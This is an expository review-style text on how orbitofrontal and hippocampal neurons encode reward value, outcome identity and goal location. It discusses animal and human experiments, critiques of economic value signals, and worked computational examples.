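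| Offer | Value of A offered | Value of B offered | Chosen value | Chosen juice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 drop of A or 2 of B | 4 | 2 | 4 | A |
| 1 drop of A or 8 of B | 4 | 8 | 8 | B |
| 2 drops of A or 4 of B | 8 | 4 | 8 | A |

In the last two rows, the monkey chooses different juices in very different amounts, but a chosen-value neuron should fire equally in both. A neuron that responded only to taste or only to volume would not show that pattern.

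The neurons also encoded value regardless of which juice was on the left and which movement the monkey made. In many other brain areas, value only strengthens or weakens activity related to what the animal sees or how it moves. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad therefore suggest that monkeys choose between goods rather than between actions.

Of the three groups, only the chosen-value neurons fully fit the definition of a common-currency signal. An offer-value neuron uses the common scale but is tied to one juice, so knowing which neuron is firing also reveals which juice it concerns. However, Xie and Padoa-Schioppa (2016), in *Neuronal Remapping and Circuit Persistence in Economic Decisions*, found that neurons tied to particular goods become tied to different ones when the context changes.

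### Changing the flavour but not the value

When an experiment uses only a few juices, some feature of the juices may happen to correlate with their value, and a neuron that responds to that feature will look like a value neuron. McDannald, Esber and colleagues (2014), in *Orbitofrontal neurons acquire responses to ‘valueless’ Pavlovian cues during unblocking*, avoided this problem by changing an outcome without changing its value.

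Their method, unblocking, starts like a blocking experiment, but the experimenter changes the outcome when introducing the new cue, so the animal has something to learn about that cue. Suppose a rat expects chocolate milk and receives vanilla milk of equal value. The reward prediction error is zero, so a rat that stores only value should learn nothing about the new cue, whereas one that stores outcomes can learn that the cue predicts vanilla.

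Six thirsty rats learned that an odour led to two drops of milk, either chocolate or vanilla. The experimenters then followed this odour with one of three new ones. One new odour led to the usual two drops, another to two drops of the other flavour, and the third to an extra drop of the usual flavour. In tests straight after these sessions, the rats showed no preference between the flavours. They could probably tell the two apart, since other rats learned to avoid whichever flavour the experimenters had paired with illness.

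When the new odours later came without milk, the rats at first waited longer at the well after the odours that had signalled a new flavour or an extra drop than after the one that had signalled no change. In the orbitofrontal cortex, 135 neurons responded to at least one odour. Of these, 55 responded to all four odours, and more strongly to the new ones, so they may have signalled novelty. Another 43 responded to the flavour odour, the extra-drop odour or both, and 38 of them fired more to these odours than to the no-change odour.

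If the neurons had encoded only general value, they should have responded no more to the flavour odour than to the no-change odour. But a neuron that responds to both a new flavour and an extra drop might signal only that the outcome will differ from usual, not how. However, the neurons' responses to the odours correlated with their responses to the milk itself, which gives some support to the idea that they encoded a particular outcome.

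The extra-drop neurons could still have encoded value. Lopatina, McDannald and colleagues (2015), in *Lateral orbitofrontal neurons acquire responses to upshifted, downshifted, or blocked cues*, tested this in 18 rats with new odours that predicted a larger, a smaller or an unchanged drop of chocolate milk. A neuron that encodes value should fire most to the odour for the larger drop and least to the odour for the smaller one. Of 60 neurons that responded to the larger-drop odour, only five showed this pattern, no more than expected by chance. Another 19 responded to the larger-drop odour alone, and 16 responded similarly to the larger-drop and smaller-drop odours.

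These results conflict with the juice recordings less directly than they might seem to. The monkeys had to compare two juices on every trial, but the rats had no such choice to make, and a brain might compute a common value only when a choice requires one. The rats had also first smelled the new odours only a day or two earlier, and Lopatina and colleagues limit their conclusion to early learning.

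### Identity and value in people

Researchers have also used functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity, to look for the same distinction in people. *Segregated encoding of reward-identity and stimulus-reward associations in human orbitofrontal cortex* (Klein-Flügge, Barron and colleagues, 2013) used adaptation, in which a brain region tends to respond less when the same neurons become active twice in quick succession. The researchers linked each food reward with two different pictures and controlled for the value of the foods. If a region responds less to a picture after a different picture for the same food, its neurons must represent the food and not just the picture.

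A region towards the middle and rear of the orbitofrontal cortex represented the food in this way. A region farther forward and to the side also carried information about the food, but that information depended on which picture had predicted the food.

Howard, Gottfried and colleagues (2015), in *Identity-specific coding of future rewards in the human orbitofrontal cortex*, used appetising food odours and compared patterns of activity rather than overall activity levels. Kahnt (2022) recounts in *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Expectation-Guided Decision-Making* that patterns in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex depended on which odour people expected. The medial part carried information about value regardless of the odour.

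That suggests a partial division of labour, with identity represented more laterally and value more medially. The lateral part's stronger connections with sensory areas fit this pattern. However, in Klein-Flügge's experiment a medial region represented food independently of the picture, and area 13, where Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found value neurons, is also among the areas where other researchers tend to find identity signals. The monkey recordings show that neurons for chosen value and neurons for chosen juice can occur in the same area. Functional MRI combines the activity of very many neurons, so a mixed region could appear to encode identity under one analysis and value under another.

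Learning which outcome to expect also requires a learning signal, but the ordinary prediction error δ is zero when one outcome replaces an equally good one. *Identity prediction errors in the human midbrain update reward-identity expectations* reports that the same part of the midbrain responded to switches in an outcome's identity and to unexpected changes in value. The response to identity switches resembles the sensory prediction errors that Stalnaker and colleagues found in dopamine neurons, and such a signal could update expectations in the orbitofrontal cortex.

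### Why devaluation needs both

To pass a devaluation test without tasting the outcome again, an animal has to combine what a cue predicts with what the outcome is worth now:

$$\text{worth of cue} = \sum_{o} P(o \mid \text{cue}) \times u(o)$$

P(o | cue) is the probability that the cue leads to outcome o, and u(o) is the current worth of that outcome. Suppose one tone always leads to chocolate milk and another to vanilla milk, and a drop of either milk is worth 1 to a rat. The rat then drinks chocolate milk until another drop is worth 0.2. The worth of the chocolate tone falls to 0.2 at once, while the worth of the vanilla tone stays at 1.

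A rat that had stored only a value of 1 for each tone would not know which value to lower. To learn this, it would have to hear the chocolate tone again and find the milk disappointing. Knowing which outcome to expect is not enough either, because a rat might correctly expect chocolate milk and still act on the milk's old value.

Charbonneau and Rich (2026), in *Wanting this, not that*, describe how animals with damage to the lateral orbitofrontal cortex keep pursuing a reward after it has become less pleasant. This behavior alone does not show whether the animals have lost the link between the cue and the outcome or their knowledge of the outcome's current value.

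Imaging suggests that the orbitofrontal cortex combines an outcome's identity with its value. Howard and Kahnt (2017), in *Identity-Specific Reward Representations in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Modulated by Selective Devaluation*, selectively devalued food odours and found that this changed the identity-specific signals. That fits the view of Lopatina and colleagues that the region represents value as one attribute of an expected outcome, not as a separate number. In their example, a cup of hot chocolate is more appealing on a ski slope than on a beach. Someone has to have the drink in mind to judge how good it would be in either place.

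### From an expected outcome to a choice

An animal might represent which outcome is coming without using that information to choose. Witkowski, Henein and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-specific reward expectations in orbitofrontal cortex guide goal-directed choices*, looked for a connection between this representation and choice in 30 hungry people. For each person they picked two food odours, such as orange and popcorn, that the person had rated about equally pleasant. Two abstract symbols predicted one odour and two predicted the other. Participants separately learned which of six cartoon planets they could search to find each odour.

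In the test, people saw two symbols before each choice between two planets. The planets appeared on random sides, so people could not prepare a left or right button press while looking at the symbols. They received no odours until the end of each block, so they could not learn from the result of each choice.

When both symbols predicted orange, for example, people more often chose a planet with orange. The size of this bias was unrelated to the small differences in how pleasant they had found the two odours. When the symbols predicted different odours, choices were close to even.

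The researchers had recorded the pattern of brain activity that the symbols for each odour produced during training. In trials with conflicting symbols, activity in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex before people chose tended to look more like the pattern for the odour they were about to pursue than the pattern for the other odour. These trials are more informative than those where both symbols agreed, because the conflicting symbols gave no overall reason to favour one odour.

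The effect is fairly fragile. When the researchers used the other participants' data to choose which part of the cortex to examine in each person, the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054), although it remained significant in a version that controlled for the symbols' appearance (p = 0.038). The result also did not hold across the whole lateral orbitofrontal cortex, and the part of this region that predicted choices overlapped only moderately with the part that distinguished the odours when both symbols agreed.

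Charbonneau and Rich conclude that the effect depended on the identity of the expected odour, not its value, and that these expectations actively shape choice. The experiment supports a weaker claim. The symbols changed what people chose, but the scans show only that a pattern in the cortex preceded the choice. People also rated the two odours equally beforehand, but may not have found them equally attractive at the moment of choice. An orange symbol might temporarily make the smell of orange more attractive, much as the sugar light made rats press the sugar lever. Identity would then determine which odour became more attractive, and a comparison of values could still decide the choice.

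Activity in the nucleus accumbens fits this possibility. When it was high, the more strongly the orbitofrontal cortex represented one expected odour, the more strongly the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex represented the button press that would obtain it. The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner side of the frontal lobe, helps evaluate actions. When accumbens activity was low, the two representations were not significantly related.

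If expecting orange leads someone to choose any planet with orange, on either side of the screen, that expectation is more like a target the person pursues than a value is. To show that the expectation is such a target, an experimenter would have to change it and see whether the person chose a different planet.

### The case against an economic value signal

Hayden and Niv question whether the brain routinely computes economic values. Economists have long treated value as a convenient way to describe choices. Milton Friedman compared people who choose well to an expert billiards player, who makes shots as if he had mastered geometry but doesn't need to know any. Hayden and Niv argue that neuroscientists turned this way of describing choices into a claim about neurons without enough evidence.

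People can choose between options without valuing them on a common scale. Someone looking for an apartment might compare prices first, and consider the neighbourhood only if the prices are similar. In laboratory studies where people decide what information to uncover, they tend to compare all the options on one attribute before moving to the next. A rule like the apartment hunter's can lead someone to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No single scale can produce those preferences, because A would have to be worth more than itself.

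An agent can also learn a policy directly. Suppose four actions lead to 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor in an actor-critic agent may learn to take the third action every time, with final weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. This policy is optimal, but the weights don't encode that the fourth action is just as good as the third or that the second is better than the first.

Hayden and Niv find signs of such learning in an experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues. People learned which of two options brought rewards more often and, separately, which of two others brought punishments less often. When they later chose between the less rewarding option from the first pair and the less punishing option from the second, they tended to pick the less punishing one. It had been the preferred option in its own pair, but its value was clearly lower than the rewarding option's.

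One of their criticisms of the neural evidence is that most experiments use few options. Suppose each neuron's responses rank three juices at random, regardless of their value. There are six possible orders, so about one neuron in six will match the order of the juices' value by chance, and another one in six will match the reverse order. Recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex do contain some neurons that fire more as value rises and others that fire less, while most show no relation to value.

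This explanation works less well for the juice-choice task, where both the type and the amount of juice varied. Chosen-value neurons followed a combination of the two that matched the monkey's own preferences, which a random code for a few juices would not normally do.

Hayden and Niv also point to neurons whose response to an option depends on the alternative. In recordings by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the other reward in use was better, and strongly when the other was worse. Such neurons seem to encode the result of a comparison, so they cannot supply the values being compared.

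In reply, value theorists can cite Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007), *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*, which found that a neuron's response to a juice mostly stayed the same when the other juice on offer changed. Hayden and Niv acknowledge this result but think that most studies suggest otherwise.

The other reply is that neurons adjust their sensitivity to the range of values on offer, as *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* explains. Suppose a neuron's firing rate rises from 0 to 20 spikes a second as the value of the juice A on offer rises from 0 to 5. If the range doubles to 0 to 10, the neuron's slope halves, so an offer still worth 5 produces 10 spikes a second instead of 20.

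Without a correction, this adjustment would make the monkeys undervalue juice A whenever the range for A widened. Their preferences did not shift in this way, so the decision circuit must correct for the range. This answers much of the objection about context, but value theorists still have to explain how the circuit makes the correction.

Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test based on addition. A neuron that encodes value should respond similarly to a pair of cues that each promise 0.1 ml of juice and to a single, different cue that promises 0.2 ml. They knew of no experiment that had tried this. A neuron that encoded only volume would also pass, so a better test would combine different juices. In the juice example, if the monkey treats one drop of A plus two drops of B as equally good as six drops of B, the neuron should respond the same way to both offers. Researchers had already taken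 a step towards such a test by finding similar types of neurons in monkeys choosing between bundles of juices.

Experimenters infer value from choices, which creates a deeper difficulty. Training people to pay attention to an item can make them choose it more often, although the item has not improved. If that counts as a change in value, then value explains little beyond the choices. If it doesn't, the training should not affect neurons that encode value, but Hayden and Niv report that activity in the orbitofrontal cortex changes along with people's preferences.

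They accept that the brain can calculate values when it needs to, so their argument is compatible with there being neurons that really encode value in the juice-choice task. They dispute that choices normally depend on such neurons. Recordings alone cannot settle this, so Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, stimulated the orbitofrontal cortex while monkeys chose.

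## Whether orbitofrontal value signals serve learning or choice

Stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex may change an animal's choices even if the animal doesn't compare its options there, because an expected value has two uses. An animal can compare it with the values of other options to choose the best one, or with the reward that arrives to correct its expectation for next time. Suppose a rat expects 0.8 from a left port and 0.3 from a right one. To choose a port, it needs both numbers before it moves, but to learn after going left, it needs only the 0.8 to compare with the water it gets. The critic in an actor-critic agent estimates value only for learning.

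Most choice experiments cannot show whether a value signal serves learning or choice, because the animal learns about the same option it has just chosen. For example, the firing of the chosen-value neurons that Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found in monkeys might be part of the decision, or it might be a prediction that the brain compares with the juice the monkey receives.

### A task that separates the two uses

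In *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, Miller, Botvinick and colleagues (2022) used a task in which rats chose between one pair of ports but learned about another. A rat started each trial at a central port and then chose the top left or top right port. One of these led to the bottom left port on 80% of trials and to the bottom right port on 20%, and the other had the opposite probabilities. A sound and then a light signalled which bottom port was open, and the rat had to go there. One bottom port gave water on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these probabilities swapped from time to time without warning.

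To do well, a rat has to keep track of which bottom port is better and pick the top port that usually leads to it. Miller and colleagues modelled this as planning. The model stores a value V for each bottom port and uses those values to calculate a value Q for each top port:

$$Q(c) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid c)\,V(o)$$

P(o | c) is the probability that top port c leads to bottom port o. Suppose each top port leads to the bottom port on its own side with probability 0.8 and to the other with probability 0.2, and both bottom ports have a value of 0.5. The rat chooses top left, ends up at bottom right and finds water, which raises that port's value to 0.75. Top left is now worth 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.55, and top right is worth 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.7. A planning rat should therefore switch to top right, whereas a rat that only stored a value for each top port would choose top left again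 because that choice had just led to water.

All 19 rats showed the planner's pattern, mixed with a tendency to repeat earlier choices. Letting the model also learn values for the top ports directly did not improve its fit. The rats therefore seem to have calculated the values they used to choose, and learned values only for the bottom ports, where they had no choice. A neuron that helps a rat choose should track the values of the top ports, and one that helps it learn should track the value of the bottom port it has reached.

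The researchers recorded 477 units, each a single neuron or a small cluster, in the orbitofrontal cortex of six rats. Rats usually pick the better top port, so a neuron that fires for every left choice will also seem to respond to the left port's higher value. The researchers therefore measured how much of the variation in firing each value explained after they accounted for choices, rewards and the other values.

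As the rats entered a bottom port, 36% of the units encoded that port's value. At most 13% encoded the value of the chosen top port, and 7% encoded the difference in value between the two top ports, which is the most useful quantity for choosing. About 1% would have passed the test by chance. On average, units encoded the bottom port's value about 3.5 times as strongly as either top-port signal, but for the median unit the ratio was about 1.6. The signals useful for choosing were weak but present, so the recordings alone could not rule out the possibility that a small group of neurons drives choice.

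### Silencing the region during the task

In nine other rats, the researchers used light to silence the region on some trials. When they silenced it while the rat was at the bottom port, the rat's next choice looked less like a planner's. Silencing it between the end of that visit and the next choice had no detectable effect. The light also did not affect four rats that lacked the light-sensitive protein.

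The timing suggests a role in learning but doesn't establish one, because a rat that finds no water might decide where to go next before it leaves the port. Miller and colleagues therefore simulated three kinds of damage in their model. To disrupt choice, they reduced the influence of the top-port values, which made choices noisier. To disrupt learning, they gave the old value and the new reward separate weights in the update rule:

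$$V \leftarrow \alpha_{\text{value}}V + \alpha_{\text{reward}}R + (1 - \alpha_{\text{value}} - \alpha_{\text{reward}})\bar{V}$$

Here V̄ is the average reward from choosing at random, which is 0.5 in this task. Suppose the weights on the old value and the latest reward are both normally 0.5. A port's value might be 0.9 after a run of rewards or 0.1 after a run of failures. One more visit without water lowers these values to 0.45 and 0.05, so earlier trials still make a difference of 0.4. If silencing halves the weight on the old value, the values become 0.35 and 0.15, and earlier trials make a difference of 0.2. Water on the latest visit would add 0.5 with or without silencing.

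| What the researchers disrupted | Influence of the latest outcome | Influence of earlier outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Model: use of values to choose | Weaker | Weaker |
| Model: use of reward to learn | Weaker | Unchanged |
| Model: use of the old value to learn | Unchanged | Weaker |
| Rats: orbitofrontal activity at the bottom port | No significant change | Weaker |

Only the model that made less use of the old value reproduced the rats' behaviour. The match relies partly on a null result from nine rats (p = 0.2 for the latest outcome), so the study could have missed a small change in the latest outcome's influence. Still, a general disruption of choice should have weakened the influence of the latest outcome as well as earlier ones.

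Silencing the region made earlier outcomes count for less. According to the equation, they would have counted for more if silencing had removed the expected value only from the prediction error, R − V, and left the stored value intact, because the old estimate would then have faded less than usual. The region therefore seems to help carry the old estimate into the new one, not just supply the value that the brain subtracts from the reward. Since the rats still learned from the latest reward, Miller and colleagues conclude that the learning itself happens elsewhere in the brain.

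### Evidence that the region takes part in choosing

By contrast, experiments in Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory suggest that orbitofrontal value signals contribute to choice. In one series, monkeys saw two juice offers one after the other, then looked at a target to choose. Moderate electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex shifted their preferences towards the juice whose value varied over the wider range. Neurons there adjust their firing to the range of values, so the same increase in firing represents a larger increase in value when the range is wider. If two extra spikes a second represent an increase of 0.5 when the range is 5, they represent an increase of 1 when it is 10. The shift is strong evidence that these signals can influence choice, because the researchers could predict its direction from what the neurons encode.

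A strong current of 125 microamps during the second offer also made choices more variable. Because such a current can spread to nerve fibres that serve other areas, this did not establish that the monkeys were comparing values in the orbitofrontal cortex. Ballesta and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with only 5 to 15 microamps. Stimulation during the second offer again made choices more variable, without shifting the monkeys' preferences between the juices, but stimulation during the first offer did not make choices more variable.

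A monkey can value each juice as it appears, but it can compare them only after seeing the second. Stimulation during the second offer made choices more variable and stimulation during the first did not, which suggests that the current disrupted the comparison rather than the values themselves. The monkeys did not make more errors or respond more slowly, which counts against a loss of motivation. Learning cannot explain the result either, because the current affected choices on the same trial, before any juice arrived. But the current might have disturbed the monkey's memory of the first offer, which the comparison also requires. Stimulation also adds abnormal activity, so it can disrupt a choice even if the animal could have chosen without the region.

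Silencing a region tests whether the animal needs it. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, offered mice water on one side and sugar water on the other. An odour identified each drink, and the odour's concentration indicated the amount. On random trials, the researchers used light to silence the lateral orbital area, which they consider the counterpart of the monkey region, while the mice smelled the odours and chose. Choices became more variable in all seven mice. The relative value of the two drinks also shifted, but in different directions from session to session. The same light had no appreciable effect in three mice without the light-sensitive protein. Ballesta and colleagues add that the silenced mice fell back on habits such as licking the same side repeatedly. They acknowledge that the experiment could not show whether the mice had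 trouble valuing the drinks or comparing them.

Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, found a similar effect in rats. Two striped patterns on a screen signalled blackcurrant- or lemon-flavoured water, and the size of each pattern usually signalled the amount. The researchers silenced the orbitofrontal cortex only from when the patterns appeared until the rat left to make its choice. The 12 rats chose the larger drink less often, and their usual flavour preferences broke down. When the rats saw only one pattern and had no choice to make, they still responded faster for larger drinks, so they could evidently still see the patterns and recall what they were worth.

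Gore and colleagues then silenced only the fibres from the orbitofrontal cortex to the dorsomedial striatum, the upper and inner part of the striatum. This made the rats worse at choosing the larger drink but left their flavour preferences intact, so information about flavour may influence behaviour through another pathway. Silencing the orbitofrontal fibres to the mediodorsal thalamus did not affect choice.

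### A null result in rats

Two other studies in rats found that silencing part of the orbitofrontal cortex did not affect choice. In *Lateral orbitofrontal inactivation dissociates devaluation-sensitive behavior and economic choice*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2017) silenced the lateral part while rats chose between kinds of food pellet, in a task adapted from the monkeys' juice task. The silencing was effective, since it disrupted the rats' responses to a food cue in a devaluation test. The same laboratory silenced the medial part in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (Gardner, Conroy and colleagues, 2018).

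Species differences alone cannot explain this conflict, because rats needed the region in Gore's experiment but not in Gardner's. Species may still affect how the region represents the options. Many of the neurons were tied to the left or right offer in mice and rats, but to particular juices in monkeys.

The kind of reward doesn't explain it either. Miller and colleagues, whose rats worked only for water, consider the possibility that the orbitofrontal cortex matters only for choices between different kinds of goods. But silencing it had no effect when Gardner's rats chose between differently flavoured foods.

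Practice is a better explanation. In *Processing in Lateral Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required to Estimate Subjective Preference*, Gardner, Sanchez and colleagues (2020) gave experienced rats two kinds of new choice. One was between familiar foods in new amounts, such as three pellets of one against six of the other. The rats chose as consistently as they did with familiar amounts, even with the lateral orbitofrontal cortex silenced, so they had not merely memorised a response to each display.

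In the other experiment, the rats chose between two familiar foods they had never had to compare. Even normal rats needed some experience before their preferences settled. When the researchers silenced the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, the rats' choices were more variable and their preferences were further from those they showed the next day. After two more days with the same pair, silencing no longer had any effect. An earlier paper from the same laboratory, *Real-Time Value Integration during Economic Choice Is Regulated by Orbitofrontal Cortex* (2019), found that silencing also disrupted choices after the researchers changed the value of a food.

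This could explain Gore's result, because those rats learned about each pattern alone and encountered the pairs only during testing. If so, the effect of silencing should fade as the rats gain experience with the pairs, and each session could last 600 trials. The mouse result is harder to explain this way, since the mice chose between the same two drinks over many sessions. Gardner and colleagues point out that the mice had experienced only one pair, while their own rats had learned to compare many foods. Rats with that broader experience may depend less on the region.

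To reconcile the findings, Miller and colleagues suggest that the orbitofrontal cortex helps an animal revise its strategy whenever it has new information. This revision looks like learning in the two-step task, where the new information is the outcome, and like choosing in a juice task, where it may be the offers themselves. The proposal fits most of the results, but it may be broad enough to fit any result. If comparing two offers it has just seen counts as an animal revising its strategy, the proposal no longer differs from the claim that the region takes part in choice.

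### Differences within the orbitofrontal cortex

The experiments may also have affected different parts of the region. Gore and colleagues targeted its ventrolateral part, while Miller's recordings came from the lateral orbital area and a neighbouring one. Nearby parts can differ in function. In *Functional heterogeneity within the rodent lateral orbitofrontal cortex*, Panayi and Killcross (2018) linked problems with devaluation and with reversal learning, in which the rewarded and unrewarded options swap, to different parts of the lateral orbitofrontal cortex.

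*Specialized areas for value updating and goal selection* compared two orbitofrontal areas in monkeys using a devaluation test. The monkeys failed to change their choices when researchers inactivated area 13 before letting them eat their fill of one food, but chose normally when researchers inactivated it after the meal and before the choices. Although area 13 contains the value neurons from the juice-choice task, in this test the monkeys needed it to update a food's value and not to act on the new value. The study assigns goal selection to area 11, which is farther forward. Differences between subregions could explain some of the disagreement, but the rodent experiments targeted overlapping areas and still reached different results.

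To settle the question, an experiment would need to have the same animal choose and learn on every trial, using different information for each. Two patterns could show a rat which flavours are on offer and in what amounts, with new amounts each time. Each choice would usually lead to one of two further ports, whose chances of giving a reward would change without warning. The rat would have to compare the amounts shown and remember which port had recently been giving rewards.

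The experimenter would silence the same part of the orbitofrontal cortex on random trials, either while the rat looked at the patterns or when the outcome arrived. If the rat uses the region to compare options, silencing it during the patterns should make the choice on that trial depend less on the amounts. If the region serves only learning, that choice should be normal, and silencing at the outcome should weaken the influence of earlier outcomes on later choices. Repeating the test with familiar and unfamiliar pairs of flavours would show whether the region's role depends on practice. Recordings might not distinguish these possibilities, because neurons in the region could fire more when the rat expects more reward, however the brain uses that signal.

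## How the brain encodes the location of a goal

An animal that expects water, and knows how much and how soon, still has to find it. The best-known neurons that encode location are the place cells of the hippocampus. Each one fires mainly when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings, called the cell's place field. In a different environment, most place fields disappear or move to seemingly random positions, a change neuroscientists call remapping.

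Place cells indicate where an animal is, but to reach a goal, the animal must also represent where it is going. Researchers have described four kinds of neural activity that could help it do this. Some neurons fire when the animal is near a reward, wherever the reward is, and others respond to the distance or direction of the goal. The map that place cells form can become distorted around the goal. The combined activity of some neurons also indicates the animal's destination throughout its journey.

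Suppose a rat is at 40 cm on a track and its goal is at 160 cm. A place cell with a field at 40 cm fires, and so does a neuron that prefers a distance of 120 cm to the goal. A neuron that responds near rewards doesn't fire until the rat has almost arrived, whereas a destination signal already indicates 160 cm. Once the rat learns that the goal has moved to 100 cm, the place cell still fires at 40 cm, but the distance neuron does not, and the destination signal changes to 100 cm.

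### Neurons that fire near rewards

Gauthier and Tank (2018), in *A dedicated population for reward coding in the hippocampus*, imaged neurons in CA1, an output area of the hippocampus, and in the neighbouring subiculum while mice ran along a 4-metre virtual corridor. The mice received water when they reached 366 cm. The wall patterns made every point look different, so a neuron that fired there might have been responding to the view rather than to the reward. Gauthier and Tank therefore alternated the reward between 366 cm and 166 cm in blocks of trials, without marking either place.

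Of 19,618 cells recorded in six mice, 10.9% kept roughly the same firing field when the reward moved. Only 0.8% shifted their firing to stay near the reward. About a third of the cells that shifted fired before the water in both places, so neither the view nor the water could explain their activity. Five other mice switched between two corridors with different wall patterns. Most place cells remapped at random, but the cells that had fired near the reward in one corridor either fired near it in the other corridor too or had no field there.

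Mice slow down and lick before an expected reward, but several findings suggest that the neurons were not simply responding to these movements. Some began firing one or two seconds before the mouse slowed, and they stayed at baseline when a mouse stopped to rest elsewhere. After the water arrived, the mice licked more than four times as often while the neurons' activity fell by nearly half. The best control came from mistakes, when mice slowed and licked at the place that held water only in the other blocks. The neurons were then less than half as active as at the correct place, although the movements were very similar.

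These controls do not rule out expected reward as an explanation. A mouse that licked in the wrong place presumably expected some water, but it may have been less confident than in the right place. Gauthier and Tank raise this possibility. Varying the amount of water might have tested it, but they did not do this. According to a report in Neuroscience News, hippocampal activity in mice became increasingly predictive of reward over several weeks of learning, as a value estimate would.

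Experiments that did vary a goal's value have given mixed results. The review *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?* describes an experiment in a T-shaped maze where the chances of reward in the two arms changed. About 15% of CA1 cells reflected the rat's choice and its outcome. But *Insensitivity of Place Cells to the Value of Spatial Goals* found no effect of value on place cells when rats chose between two goals. In that task the rats waited at a goal for two seconds to release food elsewhere in the arena, so eating could not affect the cells' firing at the goal. This result may not apply to the cells that Gauthier and Tank found, because if those cells make up 0.8% of neurons, a recording of 200 would contain only one or two.

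### Position relative to the reward

Cells that fire close to a reward may belong to a longer sequence. In *A flexible hippocampal population code for experience relative to reward*, Sosa, Plitt and Giocomo (2025) had 11 mice run along a 450 cm virtual track with a hidden reward zone, and moved the zone seven times in two weeks. When the zone moved within the same environment, about 21% of place cells kept firing at the same point on the track. Another 16% or so, averaged over all the moves, kept firing at roughly the same position relative to the reward. Some of these fired more than 50 cm from the reward, so a cell that had fired a metre before the old zone might fire a metre before the new one.

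Together, these cells fired in a sequence that ran from one reward to the next. The order stayed the same when the mouse was moved to a new virtual environment, even though most place cells remapped. The gap between laps varied in length but had little effect on where most of these reward-sequence cells fired, so they were not simply tracking how far the mouse had run since its last reward.

Speed is harder to rule out, because mice slow down before the reward zone and speed up after it. The experimenters withheld the reward on about 15% of trials. When they aligned these trials with rewarded ones so that running speeds matched, many cells still fired differently. They also fitted a statistical model that included position, speed, acceleration and licking. Among the reward-relative cells that the model fitted well, position relative to the reward was the best predictor for 33%, speed for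 21% and position on the track for 18%. Movement therefore does not fully explain the sequence, but it may explain the firing of many individual cells in it.

More of these cells fired after the start of the reward zone than before it. After drinking, a mouse is no longer heading for that drop of water, so the sequence seems to represent progress from one reward to the next, not only the place the mouse is trying to reach.

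Gauthier and Tank concluded that cells active near the reward form a dedicated group. Sosa and colleagues followed the same neurons between days and found that cells joined and left the reward-relative group, including some that had previously fired at fixed points on the track. Gauthier and Tank compared blocks within a session, so the two results are compatible if the group stays the same for an hour but changes over days. The part of the hippocampus may also matter. *Different encoding of reward location in dorsal and intermediate hippocampus* reports that in dorsal CA1, different cells fired in anticipation of reward when its location changed, while in intermediate CA1 the same cells did so for several locations.

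### Direction and distance to the goal

Flying bats can approach a goal from many sides, whereas a mouse on a track can approach the reward from only one, so researchers can use bats to separate the direction of a goal from the animal's own position and heading. In *Vectorial representation of spatial goals in the hippocampus of bats*, Sarel, Finkelstein and colleagues (2017) trained three Egyptian fruit bats to fly winding routes around a room of about 6 by 5 metres and land in one place to eat and rest. They defined goal direction as the angle between the bat's heading and a straight line to the goal, so it is 0° when the bat flies straight at the goal and 90° when the goal is directly to one side.

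Of 309 CA1 neurons, 58 (19%) responded to goal direction. Many fired most when the bat was flying towards the goal, but the group's preferred angles covered the full circle. Nearly half of the 58 had no significant place field, so the bat's location could not explain their firing. Another 49 neurons, some of them also sensitive to direction, responded to the distance to the goal.

To test whether the bats were just sensing the goal, the experimenters hid it behind a curtain that blocked sight, echolocation and smell. In the two bats tested, 43 of 158 neurons (27%) responded to the direction of the hidden goal. These neurons responded more sharply to the goal than to the edges of the curtain, which a bat might have used as landmarks. When the experimenters moved the goal to the middle of the room, 27 of the 43 stopped responding to the direction of the old site, although the curtain was still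 there.

Expected reward could explain the neurons that prefer a heading straight towards the goal, because that heading gets the bat there soonest. It doesn't explain well why a neuron would prefer the goal at 90° to the left over 90° to the right, since the two headings are equally good. It explains the distance neurons even less well. Most of them fired hardest within two metres of landing, and Sarel and colleagues acknowledge that these might signal that a reward is close. But almost half preferred a longer distance, up to about ten metres. The value of the bat's position should keep rising until it lands, whereas a neuron that prefers ten metres fires less as the bat gets closer than that. Such a neuron can't be signalling value on its own, though many neurons with different preferred distances could together provide the information needed to calculate it.

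### Place fields that gather or point towards a goal

Many studies have found that place fields crowd around rewarded places. *Place field assembly distribution encodes preferred locations* reports that the distribution of fields closely matched how strongly animals preferred a location, and that it depended on dopamine neurons in the midbrain. Yet crowding may have little to do with planning a route. *Cortical dissociation of spatial reference frames during place navigation* points out that crowding appears mainly when animals repeat the same paths, and that studies in which animals had to keep planning new ones did not find it. In Gauthier and Tank's corridors, the small group of reward cells accounted for all of the crowding, so the fields of ordinary place cells did not cluster around the reward.

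The directions that the map's cells prefer can also be distorted. Ormond and O'Keefe (2022), in *Hippocampal place cells have goal-oriented vector fields during navigation*, recorded 456 place cells in five rats on the honeycomb maze, a set of 61 hexagonal platforms that rise and fall separately. The rat waits on one platform until two neighbouring ones rise, then steps onto one of them. To reach the food efficiently, it must choose the platform closer to the goal, even if neither leads straight there. While it waits, it looks around in all directions, so the experimenters could measure each cell's response when the rat faced away from the goal as well as towards it.

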